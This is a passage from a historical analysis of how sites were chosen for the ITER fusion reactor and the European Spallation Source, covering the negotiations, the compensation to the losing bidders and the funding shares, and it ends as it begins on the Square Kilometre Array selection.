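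Rokkasho was easier to reach by sea, which was a reasonable ground for preferring it. But the joint assessment had found no significant technical difficulty in taking heavy components to Cadarache by road, and France had promised the necessary roadworks, so transport was a weak reason to hold up the project. Ronald Parker, a former deputy director of ITER, told New Scientist that the choice was purely political and that nobody was consulting scientists about the sites.

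Even if the United States had a political motive, it need not have been Iraq. Japan and South Korea were long-standing American military allies, and Washington might have backed Japan without any quarrel with France. The war also does not explain the contest within Europe, where Blair preferred the French site even though Britain and Spain had both supported the invasion. The accusation came mainly from French politicians and the press. Even *Engine ITER with the forceps*, a later French article that presents the motive as fact, concedes that the Americans never acknowledged it.

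The dispute over the Iraq war probably made it easier for Washington to oppose the French site, but the evidence does not show that it determined the US position. The United States was due to pay only about 10% of the construction cost and had no site of its own, so it had little to lose by favouring Japan, an ally.

### Why members avoided a vote of four to two

Each side tried to persuade a member of the other to switch, which would have given it a majority of four to two. ITER's own history, written twenty years after the decision, describes such a majority as workable in politics but "not desirable for ITER".

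The members had not yet signed a treaty to build the reactor, so an outvoted government could leave. If two had left, the project would have lost at least a fifth of its money, because each member had to contribute at least 10%, and probably more, since Japan and the European Union were major contributors. The remaining members would also have had to find someone else to supply their in-kind contributions. The threat to leave was credible because the United States had already left once, and Germany had used a similar threat to delay CERN II.

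ITER has an interest in presenting its history as a success for consensus, but not everyone in 2003 was so committed to the consensus rule. After the Reston meeting, a French official, Stéphane Salord, told reporters that the members could change the voting rules to prevent another stalemate, according to China Daily (2003). But the losing side could still have left under new rules.

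## How Europe and Japan settled the ITER site, 2004 to 2005

Since a vote might have broken up the project, the six members asked their experts to compare Cadarache and Rokkasho once more. Delegations met in Vienna on 21 February 2004 and agreed on nine topics for the comparison. The IAEA's *Common Message from Second Preparatory Meeting for Ministerial Meeting for ITER* (2004) lists the topics, which include earthquakes, transport, licensing, cost, climate and living conditions.

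### The last technical comparison

The experts met on 12 and 13 March and published nothing. According to the IAEA's *ITER Update* (2004), the delegations disagreed about the meeting's purpose. Some had expected only a discussion, detailed enough for each government to reach its own decision. Others wanted a joint report describing both sites in common terms, and regretted that there wasn't one. A written report would have given one candidate something to quote against the other, which may be why some delegations were content without it. The members held no more joint technical talks on the site.

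Earthquake risk gave neither side a strong argument. Engineers expected to use seismic isolation at both sites, resting the main building on supports that absorb some of the ground's movement. In their first calculations, reported by the IAEA, they used earthquake data from both sites and found the building design acceptable. Isolation would require some redesign in both France and Japan.

The argument about the long road from the port to Cadarache was harder to settle. The French answered that Cadarache already had 3,500 researchers, 400 of them fusion specialists (The New York Times, 2004). Living conditions were also in dispute. Some European and American scientists doubted that Westerners would accept long postings to Rokkasho, in remote northern Japan. Gyung-Su Lee, the head of South Korea's fusion centre, told Physics Today that Koreans had more in common culturally with the Japanese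 than with Europeans, but that his country's researchers favoured Rokkasho only by a "slim margin".

In June the European research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, told journalists that eight of the nine criteria favoured Cadarache and that only transport was doubtful, according to CORDIS's *EU prepares strategy to secure ITER for Europe*. He was campaigning for the site. Outsiders could not check his score because the experts had published no joint findings.

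### Matching offers

The candidates then competed by offering to pay more. At the start of 2004 each had offered to pay 48% of the construction cost. In May the Daily Yomiuri reported that Japan would add ¥50 billion if it won, and by mid-June CORDIS was citing reports of ¥100 billion, or €750 million. Europe raised its offer too. Each side also promised that if it got ITER, it would pay half the cost of a facility in the other's territory for testing the materials of future fusion reactors.

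Europe and Japan formally made their offers in Vienna on 18 June. The ITER parties' *Common Message from 3rd Preparatory Meeting for ITER Decision Making* (2004) described the offers as "essentially symmetrical". A Japanese ministry report published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission also called them evenly matched and noted that the members were still split three against three. The bidding had raised the cost of hosting ITER but had not changed any member's vote.

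The two sides began to discuss what the losing side should get. On 9 September 2004 Japan sent Europe a written proposal on the roles of the host and the losing side. Kyodo's *Japan offered EU compromise over ITER* (2004) reported that if Japan became host, it would give European companies about ¥50 billion of work. Europe made a similar counter-offer in November.

France meanwhile tried to strengthen the European bid. On 11 September its research minister, François d'Aubert, wrote to the Dutch minister chairing the European Union's research council. According to *Engine ITER with the forceps*, he offered to double France's share of the construction cost from €457 million to €914 million, or 20% of the total, if Europe settled on Cadarache without further delay.

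### Europe's plan to build without Japan

Delegations expressed optimism after another Vienna meeting on 9 November. Agence Europe's *In a climate that has apparently finally calmed down* (2004) reported that Japan no longer insisted on Rokkasho and was ready to discuss a new partnership. Under Europe's idea of a "privileged partnership", Japan would accept Cadarache and get better terms than the other non-host members.

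A week later the European Commission (2004) asked governments for a new negotiating mandate. It wanted all six members to build ITER at Cadarache, but if they could not agree, Europe would go ahead "in the broadest possible partnership". Ministers approved the change unanimously on 26 November. *Europe prepares to go for fusion alone* reported that the Commission could now start the project with fewer partners if it failed to reach a deal with Japan. The likely partners were China and Russia, which already supported Cadarache.

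Building ITER without Japan, the United States and South Korea would have been expensive but possible. Construction was expected to cost €4.57 billion. If Europe paid 50% and China and Russia 10% each, they would be 30% short, or about €1.4 billion. France's extra €457 million would cover a third of the gap. Italy, Spain and Switzerland had also volunteered to pay more, according to Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005). The group would still have had to replace the components and expertise that the other three countries were due to supply.

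ITER's own history calls the proposal "part threat, part actual prospect" and says it had "a sobering effect". The proposal first angered Japan. An observer close to the talks told Physics Today that the Europeans had made "a serious tactical error" by assuming that Japan would back out. Satoru Ohtake, a Japanese negotiator, complained that Europe would not discuss the two roles separately from the site, and that it wanted Cadarache in return for the "cheapest possible" compensation.

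Europe's chief negotiator, Achilleas Mitsos, weakened the threat by saying that it would be a failure if Japan did not take part. But Japan was poorly placed to make a similar threat, because the United States, its most powerful supporter, would probably have objected to a rival project. Raymond Orbach, the American official responsible for ITER, still supported Rokkasho but thought it essential to keep all six members together.

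### The other four members step back

*ITER Update* (2004), a fusion newsletter, reported that by December China, Russia, South Korea and the United States were pressing Europe and Japan to settle the site between themselves and bring the result back to the six ministers. The four eventually agreed to accept whichever site Europe and Japan chose, according to ESFRI, which gives no date.

This turned a negotiation among six governments into one between two. Neither candidate could now win by recruiting a seventh government or getting one of the four to change sides, so neither had much reason to offer those governments anything. The four also gave up the chance to get something in return for their support. They had less at stake than the candidates, since each expected to pay 10% wherever ITER went, and all of them were losing time.

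### The disputed agreement in Geneva

On 12 April 2005 the new European research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, met Japan's science minister, Nariaki Nakayama, and both promised to do everything possible to reach a decision before the G8 summit in July. Europe's research ministers welcomed the meeting but reaffirmed their position of the previous November, according to the Competitiveness Council's *ITER* (2005).

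Mitsos and a Japanese vice-minister, Tetsuhisa Shirakawa, agreed on terms in Geneva on 5 May. They did not publish the text, but d'Aubert announced a "technical agreement" the same day and said it could lead Japan to withdraw its bid. The next day, a Japanese official denied that Japan had ever suggested it would concede. CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting* reported that Japan considered a diplomatic protest. President Jacques Chirac declared in May, during a campaign over the European constitution, that France was about to win. AFP's *ITER Deal Brings A Welcome End To Divisive Talks* (2005) noted that his claim surprised even the European Commission.

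The French were probably right about where the talks were heading. Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan, EU reach basic agreement over ITER* (2005) reported just after the Geneva meeting that the Japanese government was preparing to give up its bid. But Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, wanted the reactor. The government feared that if it openly abandoned the bid, Aomori would refuse an unrelated plan to store spent nuclear fuel there, according to AFP's *Japan To Ask EU To 'Joint Host' Revolutionary Nuclear Reactor* (2005). It therefore wanted Europe to call Japan a "joint host" even if the reactor went to France.

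### Terms written before the roles were assigned

The Geneva text, the European Union and Japan's *Joint Paper* (2005), refers only to "the Host" and "the non-Host" without naming either. The members assigned the roles 54 days later, in the ITER parties' *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005). Formally, then, the two sides set the terms before anyone had decided which of them would host. Even a footnote on exchange rates based the final payments on the currency of whichever side did not host.

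This method encourages fair terms for much the same reason as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a slice. The cutter expects to get the worse slice, so makes the slices as equal as possible. A side that thinks it has an even chance of hosting gains nothing on average by changing the compensation, because an extra €100 million for the non-host would cost it €100 million if it won and bring it €100 million if it lost. It also has good reason to avoid terms that would leave the loser much worse off.

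The incentive weakens as the outcome becomes clearer. A side that is 90% sure of hosting would lose €80 million on average from the same €100 million increase (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100), so it would argue for lower compensation. The other side, if it agreed about the odds, would argue for more. Whatever the text called them, the two sides would then be bargaining over how much the likely host should pay the other to give up the site.

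By May 2005 the talks were probably closer to this second case. Europe had told its negotiators to secure the site for Cadarache, and Japanese newspapers expected their government to withdraw. The outcome was less certain in September 2004, when Japan, still hoping to host, offered European firms about ¥50 billion of work. Under the Geneva terms, the host would give the non-host's firms about ¥57 billion of work. Kyodo's *Japan remains committed to ITER bid, says official* (2005) cited sources who called the agreed conditions almost the same as those each side had proposed earlier. Europe could hardly deny Japan terms like those it had been offered, and Japan had little basis for demanding much more.

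The neutral wording also let Japan settle what it would get in return for withdrawing without admitting that it would withdraw. This helped a government worried about Aomori, and it explains some of the Japanese anger when d'Aubert spoke too soon.

### The Moscow decision and what each side gave

About a week before ministers met in Moscow on 28 June 2005, Japan told Europe that it would give up its bid. The meeting took 70 minutes, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. The ministers' declaration named Cadarache as the site, Europe as the host and Japan as the non-host. The table gives the main terms, with amounts based on the €4.57 billion estimate in 2000 prices.

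| Item | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | Pays 50% (€2,285 million), plus site preparation | Pays 10% (€457 million) |
| Supply of components | 40% | 20% (about €914 million) |
| Staff posts | 40% | 20% |
| Research projects in Japan | Pays €339 million | Pays €339 million |
| Director-general | Supports a Japanese candidate | Proposes the candidate |
| Headquarters | Houses part of the headquarters | Gets some functions, including many council meetings |
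| Voting | Accepts a system in which it cannot dominate | Has more influence than if the largest contributor could decide alone |
| Demonstration reactor | Supports Japan as host if several governments build one together | May bid with Europe's support |

The four members other than Europe and Japan were each to pay 10% of the construction cost. Japan was to pay the same share but receive 20% of the work and posts, twice as much as each of those four. The extra 10% came entirely from Europe's 50% share of the work and posts.

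Europe committed about €796 million to Japan, equal to 17% of the estimated construction cost. Of this, €457 million was for component orders and €339 million was for research projects. Japan gained less than the full amount because its firms had to make the components in return for the money. Those firms gained profit, jobs and experience in building parts of a fusion reactor. European firms lost the orders, though European taxpayers still paid for them.

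The research projects were called the *Broader Approach*, after the study that ministers had requested at Reston in December 2003. Official texts agree on €339 million from each side but differ on the equivalent in yen. The Joint Paper gives ¥49 billion, while the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006) and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission both give ¥46 billion, which fits the exchange rate better. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) mistakenly printed the sum as $49 billion instead of ¥49 billion.

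Japan could choose the projects from an agreed list. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Ministry eyes 3 ITER-related facilities for Aomori Prefecture* (2005), its science ministry had picked three facilities for Rokkasho by September 2005. Aomori, the prefecture where Rokkasho is located, would therefore get something from the bid. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2006) later listed three centres: one for designing the demonstration reactor, one for running ITER experiments remotely and one for simulating fusion on computers.

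The final Broader Approach agreement, signed in February 2007, grouped these centres into one institute. According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones*, it also covered a new Japanese tokamak and engineering design work for the materials-testing facility. The design work was less than Japan might have expected in 2004, when the two candidates were offering to help build the facility itself.

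Some of the other promises required little of Europe. Supporting a Japanese director-general cost no money, and the members unanimously accepted Japan's nominee, Kaname Ikeda, that November. The promise about the demonstration reactor applied only if governments decided to build one together. Europe could promise Japan only its own support, not other members' votes, so the promise was worth much less than a guaranteed site.

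### How India's arrival changed the shares

India joined on 6 December 2005. If it had paid 10% like the other non-host members, contributions would have totalled 110%. The members instead divided the original cost into eleven parts, as the European Commission explains. Europe would pay five elevenths, or 45.5%, and each of the other six would pay one eleventh, or 9.1%.

India's contribution lowered the other members' initial payments, and they kept the savings as a reserve. If the project needed more money and the council agreed unanimously, the members would provide up to another 10% of the original estimate, divided in the same way. Europe's total could then reach 50% of that estimate and every other member's 10%, as members had promised before India joined.

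The shares would change again once ITER was running, with Europe paying 34% of the operating costs, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four 10% each. Japan would therefore pay the same share as the smaller contributors only during construction.

The members also worked out the voting system promised in the Geneva terms. During construction, Europe would have three votes and each of the other six members one, and a decision would need six of the nine votes. Although Europe was paying nearly half the cost, it needed the support of three other members to pass anything. The others could outvote it only if all six agreed. Some decisions required unanimity, and Europe kept a veto on matters involving the French regulations that applied to the reactor.

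### Why Japan conceded

Yasuo Shimomura, the Japanese scientist who led ITER's international team, told Physics Today that Japan gave way because it "really wants to promote ITER" and more delay would damage the whole fusion programme. This may well have been true, but delay hurt Europe too, so fear of delay better explains why both sides wanted a deal by the summer of 2005 than why the reactor went to France.

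The compensation was generous enough for Nakayama to present the result as a success, and he told AFP that Japan had secured a status that "amounts to being a secondary host". Yet Japan could probably have had much the same money months earlier. Physics Today described a plan from autumn 2004 in which Europe would contribute sums equal to 58% of the construction cost and Japan 18%, with the surplus going to fusion facilities in Japan. In the final deal, construction and the Broader Approach together came to about 57% for Europe and 17% for Japan. Some of the other terms may have improved, but the money hardly changed, so it does not explain why Japan did not agree until June.

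Hosting would also have cost Japan much more than joining as a non-host member. The host would pay half of the ¥570 billion construction cost, or ¥285 billion, and also have to prepare the site, while a non-host member would pay ¥57 billion. Kyodo reported that the Finance Ministry was worried about the expense. Scientists in other fields feared for their own budgets. These doubts may have been present from the start. A person involved in the negotiations for Europe told Physics Today that, a year before the deadlock, Japan had given signs that it would not spend heavily. This person thought American encouragement had since changed Japan's attitude.

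Europe's threat to go ahead without Japan is the best explanation for why Japan gave way. Europe had the better fallback if the talks failed, with a plan, two likely partners and several governments willing to pay more. Japan would have had to build a rival machine, perhaps without American help, or pay to join a European project on worse terms. The threat could work as long as Japan thought Europe might carry it out.

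But the threat alone did not produce a settlement. Japan reacted angrily in November 2004 and did not concede for another seven months. In those months the two sides agreed on terms that Japan could present as a form of joint hosting, which made withdrawal easier to defend in Aomori. The Finance Ministry's doubts probably helped those who wanted to accept. This account relies on statements by people with reasons to defend their own side and on press reports of the Japanese government's thinking. Together, these causes fit the timing better than any one of them does, but the sources do not establish how much weight Japanese ministers gave to each.

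## How the European Spallation Source went to Lund, 2002 to 2014

In May 2009, European ministers voted on where to build the European Spallation Source (ESS), now in Lund in southern Sweden. The ITER members, by contrast, had avoided a majority vote on their site for fear of breaking up the project. Most of the ministers who voted on the ESS had not promised any money, and Sweden spent the next five years persuading their governments to pay.

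Scientists use beams of neutrons to study how atoms are arranged and how they move. Neutrons respond to magnetism, and they pass easily through metal, so they can show things such as the oil inside an engine. The older method of producing them uses a nuclear reactor. In a spallation source, an accelerator fires protons into a heavy metal such as mercury and knocks neutrons out of its nuclei, as Physics World's *Sweden wins race to host next-generation neutron source* explains. The laboratory then slows the neutrons and guides them to instruments around the target. *Focus Lund* (Malm, McFaul and colleagues, 2008), the Swedish team's bid document, puts the neutron yield at almost ten times that of a reactor for the same heat.

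### How smaller countries revived the project

Germany led the early planning in the 1990s and hoped to build ESS at its research centre in Jülich. In 1999 an OECD forum recommended one powerful spallation source each for North America, Asia and Europe, and the United States and Japan soon began building theirs. The European plan collapsed in 2002, according to *Unpreparedness and risk in Big Science policy* (Hallonsten, 2015). Its backers presented a €1.5 billion design in Bonn that May, with two candidate sites in Germany, two in Britain and one in Scandinavia. But Germany's science council ranked ESS below other large projects, the government dropped it, and the British candidates also withdrew.

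The largest countries had other priorities. Germany was investing in the XFEL and another accelerator, France wanted ITER, and Britain planned to upgrade its existing spallation source. Many neutron researchers also feared that governments would pay for ESS by cutting an upgrade of the research reactor in Grenoble. Colin Carlile, a former head of that reactor, told Hallonsten that scientists had shown "a kind of acceptance that it is never going to happen".

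The Scandinavian team carried on with an office of two or three people, and new candidates appeared in Bilbao, in northern Spain, and Debrecen, in eastern Hungary. None of the three countries had built a scientific facility this large. Physics Today's *Scattered countries revive hope for European Spallation Source* (2008) credits their bids with reviving the project. The bidders and scientists elsewhere persuaded ESFRI to put ESS on its 2006 list of priority facilities, which included 35 of about 200 proposals. The planners cut the design from two targets to one, which saved about €500 million and brought the cost to about €1.4 billion.

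### Three bids

Sweden officially entered the contest in February 2007, and Carlile was soon running its campaign. The government offered 30% of the construction cost and 10% of the operating cost. It hoped to raise another 15% of the construction cost from Nordic and Baltic countries and 5% from business. It expected other members to pay the remaining half in proportion to national income.

The offer was smaller than the 30% suggests, because a laboratory costs more to run than to build. By Lund's own estimates, Sweden would pay roughly €410 million for construction and then €10 million a year, or about 15% of the cost of building ESS and running it for its planned 40 years.

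Lund's site was a field next to the planned MAX IV, a laboratory that would study materials with X-rays. Researchers could use both, and the two laboratories could share buildings and services. The XFEL in Hamburg was only 300 kilometres away, and Copenhagen was across a bridge. Denmark joined the bid in April 2008, the first formal partnership by any of the three candidates. The team planned to put a data centre in Copenhagen.

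Bilbao began with more money. Bermejo (2009) writes in *What will happen to the ESS-Bilbao candidacy?* that the bid grew out of a plan for a regional neutron source with about €350 million of support. Physics Today expected the host to pay between €300 million and €400 million, so Bilbao had roughly the right amount from the start. Spain also set up a national fund to pay for construction and let partners contribute later. This would have helped governments with tight budgets, but Spain would have borne the risk that they never paid.

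Debrecen is Hungary's second city. Hungary had a strong community of neutron scientists, and the bid's director, László Rosta, worked at the neutron centre in Budapest. The Hungarian and Spanish teams shared a scientific director and an international advisory board, even though they were competing to host the same facility.

This cooperation had limits. In September 2008 the Bilbao team called for a new basic design for ESS, which the Hungarian and Scandinavian teams jointly rejected in *Response from ESS-Hungary and ESS-Scandinavia*, posted by Vettier (2008). They argued that earlier studies had already covered the same questions. They said the main gain would be an accelerator about 100 metres shorter, which would matter only on a cramped site, and that Debrecen and Lund had enough space. They wanted the site chosen before the remaining design work, which would cost about €30 million, because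 slopes and groundwater would affect the design.

Bermejo, a former adviser to the Bilbao bid, blames the Spanish campaign for wasting its early lead. He says it was too political, lacked a prominent enough scientific director and had no executive committee for the second half of 2007. International experts had urged Bilbao to start building a smaller laboratory at once, to prove it could handle the larger one. The smaller laboratory might have helped, but Bermejo was also campaigning for a new accelerator near Bilbao when he wrote this.

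### The 2008 review

Most of the countries that might join did not know enough about the sites to choose one, so ESFRI organised a technical assessment. A working group of national delegates, chaired by Paul Zinsli of Switzerland, sent the candidates a questionnaire in February 2008 and gave them until 25 April to answer in at most 50 pages.

The questionnaire covered the design, costs, financing, law, environment and living conditions. It asked candidates to separate costs that depended on the site from those that did not, which would have helped with disputes like the one between France and Spain over ITER. It also asked which countries had already promised support, and whether they expected preferential treatment in return. Lund gave its costs in some detail. It included €346 million for eventually dismantling the laboratory, doubling its consultants' estimate to allow for uncertainty.

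The working group then chose a panel of experts, chaired by Catherine Cesarsky, with Norbert Holtkamp and Thom Mason as members. The panel studied the answers and visited all three sites. The candidates had agreed to the panel's membership and task in advance, which made it hard for them to attack the method afterwards, as governments had done with the CERN II assessment.

ESFRI endorsed the panel's report in September 2008 and sent it to Europe's research ministers. The panel found that any of the three sites could host ESS, with differences in detail, and did not rank them. Each candidate could therefore quote the parts that suited it. In its statement, *ESS Scandinavia’s Prague Round Table* (Långberg, 2009), the Lund team emphasised the panel's praise for the planned MAX IV next door and for Lund's readiness to start construction.

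### Failed talks and a growing coalition

The three candidates next tried to choose a site themselves, in meetings on neutral ground chaired by the Swiss delegate to ESFRI. They came to understand each other better and agreed on some principles, but not on a site. ESFRI reports that they could not find a workable way to compensate the losers, either with another facility or with a share of the tasks.

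In mid-2008, Peter Allenspach, who chaired the European association of neutron users, warned in Physics Today that the project would "lose steam" without a decision within a year. Germany chaired separate meetings in the autumn and winter of 2008–09 for interested countries without a site of their own. The meetings gave some idea of which site each country preferred, but did not produce a decision.

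Sweden used the time to gather partners and money. In April 2009 Denmark promised 12.5% of the construction cost and Norway formally backed Lund. On 27 April the Swedish research minister, Lars Leijonborg, gave a binding guarantee that half the construction cost would be covered. That half included the Danish share and expected contributions from other Nordic and Baltic countries and from business. At least 40% of the total cost would come in cash, which ESS could use to hire a strong central team.

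On the same day, four Swedish organisations, including Lund University and the national research council, agreed to fund part of MAX IV. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had feared that ESS would be built at MAX IV's expense. The agreement eased that conflict and made the promise of two neighbouring laboratories more believable. Hallonsten calls it a major factor in Lund's victory.

The rotation of the European Union's presidency added a deadline. The Czech Republic, which had no site in the contest, held the presidency until the end of June 2009. Sweden would take over in July, Spain in January 2010 and Hungary in January 2011. ESFRI notes that these incoming presidencies could not manage the choice because they were candidates themselves. The Czech government formed a core group of countries interested in paying for ESS and planned two meetings alongside gatherings of EU research ministers,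 in Prague in early May and in Brussels on 28–29 May.

### The vote of 28 May 2009

The ministers voted in Brussels on the evening of 28 May. Seven countries supported Lund, including France and Germany, and two more said they would vote with the majority, according to Labmate Online's *Lund to Host 1.3 Billion Euro Research Centre* (2009). Softpedia's *The device costs $2 billion to make* (2009), citing Nature News, names these two as Italy and Switzerland and adds that Britain and the Czech Republic abstained. Physics World reports nine countries for Lund and one for a rival. The accounts are consistent, since seven supporters, two countries siding with the majority, two abstentions and one vote for a rival make up the twelve backers that Softpedia mentions.

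The meeting was probably held in Brussels on 28 May, although ESFRI and Hallonsten's 2012 article place it in Prague on 29 May. Physics World reported the vote on the morning of the 29th, and both ESS (2010) and Hallonsten's later work give Brussels on the 28th. The confusion may have come from an earlier meeting planned for Prague.

ESFRI concluded that the commitments of the Nordic countries and Germany's clear support for Lund were politically decisive. Germany no longer had a site of its own, and its support made Lund look much more likely to attract other large contributors. Lund's guarantee helped in a similar way, because it left the other countries only half the construction cost to cover.

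The vote was possible partly because it committed the ministers to little. ESS had no detailed technical design or full financing plan. The meeting produced no binding agreement, and Hallonsten writes that its only effect was to put ESS in Lund if anyone built it. A minister who disliked the result did not need a veto, because their country could decline to pay. ITER's members had more to lose, because they were negotiating the site and their contributions together.

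### What Spain and Hungary did next

The losing candidates did not concede immediately. Rosta called the vote an "opinion" and said it was not a final decision. But Spain could not block Lund, and most of the countries that might have paid for a laboratory in Bilbao had chosen the other site. On 10 June, thirteen days after the vote, Spain and Sweden signed an agreement to cooperate.

Spain would provide a site for testing components, a facility in Bilbao for making parts of the accelerator, and a centre from which Spanish scientists could use ESS remotely. This let the Bilbao team use its expertise. The compensation was much weaker than what Japan received for giving up ITER, because ESS describes these roles as Spain's contributions to the project, not as gifts from the host. Bermejo complained in September that Spain was the only country to have signed an agreement with Sweden, although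 the ministers' recommendation was not binding.

Hungary waited until 18 December 2009 to recognise Lund. It promised in-kind contributions and some money for the design work, and received a seat on the ESS steering committee, as the other partners had. ESS did not announce any facility in Hungary comparable to the one in Bilbao.

Hungary did get part of another European laboratory at about the same time. Planners first intended to build the Extreme Light Infrastructure (ELI), a group of very powerful lasers, at one site, but later divided it among the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. While the split was still under discussion, ESFRI said that financial and political considerations were outweighing technical ones. The European Union's structural funds, which support its poorer regions, could help pay for construction. ESFRI worried that the host countries would have to spend this money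 by a fixed deadline and might then struggle to keep the lasers running.

Neither ESFRI nor Hallonsten says that Hungary gave up ESS in return for a share of the laser project ELI, though the timing might suggest such a deal. ESFRI also remarks that the candidates could not agree on replacement projects, which is evidence against a deal, at least during the candidates' own talks. Hungary was eligible for structural funds anyway, so it could have qualified for ELI without bargaining over ESS.

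### ESFRI's lessons

ESFRI published its advice on choosing sites in November 2009, between Spain's agreement and Hungary's. It stressed that politicians should take over from the experts at the right time. In the ESS contest, leading politicians became involved early, and national prestige made the bargaining harder. But ESFRI thought competition among three countries had helped the project by getting politicians interested.

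ESFRI also recommended restricting the final negotiations to countries that will pay. The Brussels meeting followed this only loosely, because the voters intended to contribute but most had not said how much. ESFRI also warned governments against deals of the form "I will join your facility if you join mine", which can hold up both projects.

ESFRI advised planning compensation from the start, partly because the ESS candidates had considered it late, probably too late to influence the choice of site. ESFRI suggested looking for suitable compensation in national roadmaps, which list the research facilities each country hopes to build or join, but many countries had not yet written one.

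The ESS contest supports this advice only in part. Spain accepted defeat within two weeks, although nobody had agreed on its compensation beforehand. Earlier planning might have helped the talks among the candidates succeed and brought Hungary in sooner. But a clear majority for one site seems to have done more to end the contest than any offer to the losers.

### Five years without a full budget

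Thirteen countries began the next phase of the project in October 2009. In February 2011, representatives of 17 countries met in Paris and signed a memorandum accepting Lund as the site. According to ESS, they also promised their best efforts to start construction within a reasonable time. They still did not say how much each country would pay.

In the meantime, Sweden funded the design through a company it set up in 2010 to run the project. Sweden was the company's only source of income until Denmark began contributing in 2012. By the end of 2013, Sweden had put in SEK 972 million (about €108 million) and Denmark SEK 185 million. The company often had little in reserve. At the end of 2012, it held SEK 23 million, enough for about two weeks at the 2013 rate of spending.

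The two hosts were in a weak bargaining position because they had staked money and prestige on Lund, while the other countries could wait without losing much. Once the site was settled, those countries had little to gain by offering more than the minimum, as with the XFEL. Germany had helped Lund to win but was the last major partner to promise money.

On 4 July 2014 Germany announced that it would pay 11% of the construction cost, which allowed construction to begin that September. Sweden would pay 35% and Denmark 12.5%. Britain promised 10%, France 8%, Italy 6%, Spain 5% and Hungary 1.5%. Five other countries took smaller shares, which left 2.5% under discussion. As co-host, Denmark got the data centre in Copenhagen, for analysing the results of experiments. Scientists there had already begun modelling the instruments.

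Sweden had raised its own share from 30% to 35% in its budget for 2010, without giving a reason. It had once hoped to get 5% from business, but the final shares include no business contribution. Sweden, Denmark and Norway together promised exactly the 50% that Leijonborg had guaranteed. This suggests that Sweden replaced the missing business money itself, although the government never said so.

The cost estimate was rising too. The table, based on Hallonsten's figures, shows the effect on Sweden.

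| Year | Estimated construction cost (SEK billion) | Sweden's share | Sweden's bill (SEK billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 11.0 | 30% | 3.30 |
| 2008 | 13.0 | 30% | 3.90 |
| 2010 | 13.0 | 35% | 4.55 |
| 2013 | 16.2 | 35% | 5.67 |
| 2014 | 16.6 | 35% | 5.81 |

Sweden's bill grew by about SEK 2.5 billion, or 76%, in seven years. If its share had stayed at 30%, it would have owed SEK 4.98 billion in 2014. The higher cost estimate therefore accounts for about two thirds of the increase and the larger share for the rest.

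Allan Larsson, a former finance minister who negotiated for Sweden, still thought it a good bargain. ESS (2019) quotes him as saying that every krona Sweden invested during construction brought two from other members. At a Swedish share of 35%, the figure is closer to 1.9. Some of the other members' contribution was equipment made in their own countries, so that money was not spent in Sweden.

### Did Sweden take too great a risk?

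Hallonsten calls the Swedish campaign a "warning example". Sweden had never hosted a large international laboratory, and he argues that its government had no long-term plan for paying its share and no reserve for higher costs. Nobody had properly evaluated whether ESS suited Swedish science better than alternatives such as MAX IV.

He points out that the government ignored advice it had commissioned. In 2005, Larsson had recommended taking only about 3% of the construction cost from the research budget, as for other international projects. Another 20–25% would come from industrial support funds and private companies, because he expected the benefits to be mainly economic. Universities and research bodies generally supported the bid on this condition. The government later decided to pay from its ordinary research budget without explaining the change.

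Hallonsten also found signs of improvisation in the accounts. The company reported receiving SEK 221 million more from the Swedish state than was reported spent by the research council, the main channel for the money. Lund University had planned to contribute SEK 55 million a year for ten years, but the government then told it to find SEK 282 million in 2014 alone.

But his figures do not show that ESS had harmed other Swedish research. Annual research funding rose by SEK 6.6 billion between 2007 and 2014, more than Sweden's entire share of the construction cost. He estimated that the payments planned at the time would cover Sweden's share by about 2025 or 2026. He accepts that any host would be somewhat unprepared for such a project, and that turning it down might have been irresponsible.

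Thomasson and Carlile (2017), in *Science facilities and stakeholder management*, tell the story from the managers' perspective. They argue that the interests of the governments and other parties involved often conflicted with those of the project, and that key decisions depended heavily on individuals and their relationships. In their account, managers had to keep adjusting to political demands they could not control. Carlile had led the Lund bid and then ESS itself, so he knew these negotiations first-hand but also had a reputation to defend.

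The two accounts are mostly compatible. Sweden could hardly have avoided spending money before its partners committed, because they would not commit to a project without a design. It could, however, have set aside a reserve or explained why it had abandoned Larsson's plan. Hallonsten's criticism is strongest on these points, where he relies on public budgets. The worst outcome he feared, an unfinished laboratory abandoned by its main investors, had not happened by 2014. But the partners' pledges did not automatically cover cost increases, so Sweden might still have to pay more than 35%.

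## How the Square Kilometre Array wrote its selection rules, 2005 to 2011

Experts reviewed the three candidate sites for the European Spallation Source and approved all of them without ranking them. The agencies funding the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) used that review as a model, but they wanted their own experts to name a preferred site. The agencies therefore had to agree in advance on who would judge the sites, what evidence the judges would see and how much each criterion would count.

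Insiders wrote the fullest history of the contest. *The Square Kilometre Array*, by Schilizzi, Ekers and colleagues, draws on the committees' minutes and emails. Schilizzi directed the project from 2003 to 2011, and two of his three co-authors worked for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

### What the telescope needs from a site

The SKA combines the signals from many antennas so that they work as one very large telescope. The plan in 2006 was to spread thousands of antennas over 3,000 kilometres, with half of them in a central area 5 kilometres across (Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy, *Australia and Southern Africa short-listed for Giant Radio Telescope*, 2006). By 2011 the expected cost was €1.5 billion (Space Daily, *Square Kilometre Array Telescope Unveils Site Selection Process*, 2011).

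The most important requirement for the central area was radio quiet, because television transmitters, mobile phones and farm equipment give off radio waves that can hide the faint signals from space. The atmosphere also mattered, because the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer high above the ground, disturbs observations at low frequencies, and water vapour lower down disturbs those at high frequencies. Astronomers also wanted a good view of the southern sky, from a place where the centre of our galaxy passes overhead.

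### From four candidates to two

An international committee of scientists took charge of the search in 2000. It expected to choose the site itself, as astronomers had recently done for ALMA, a large telescope in the Chilean desert. By 2005 the United States had withdrawn, leaving four candidates: Australia, South Africa, China, and Argentina with Brazil. An engineer from ASTRON, the Dutch radio astronomy institute, measured interference at all four sites that year, and each candidate monitored its own site for about a year.

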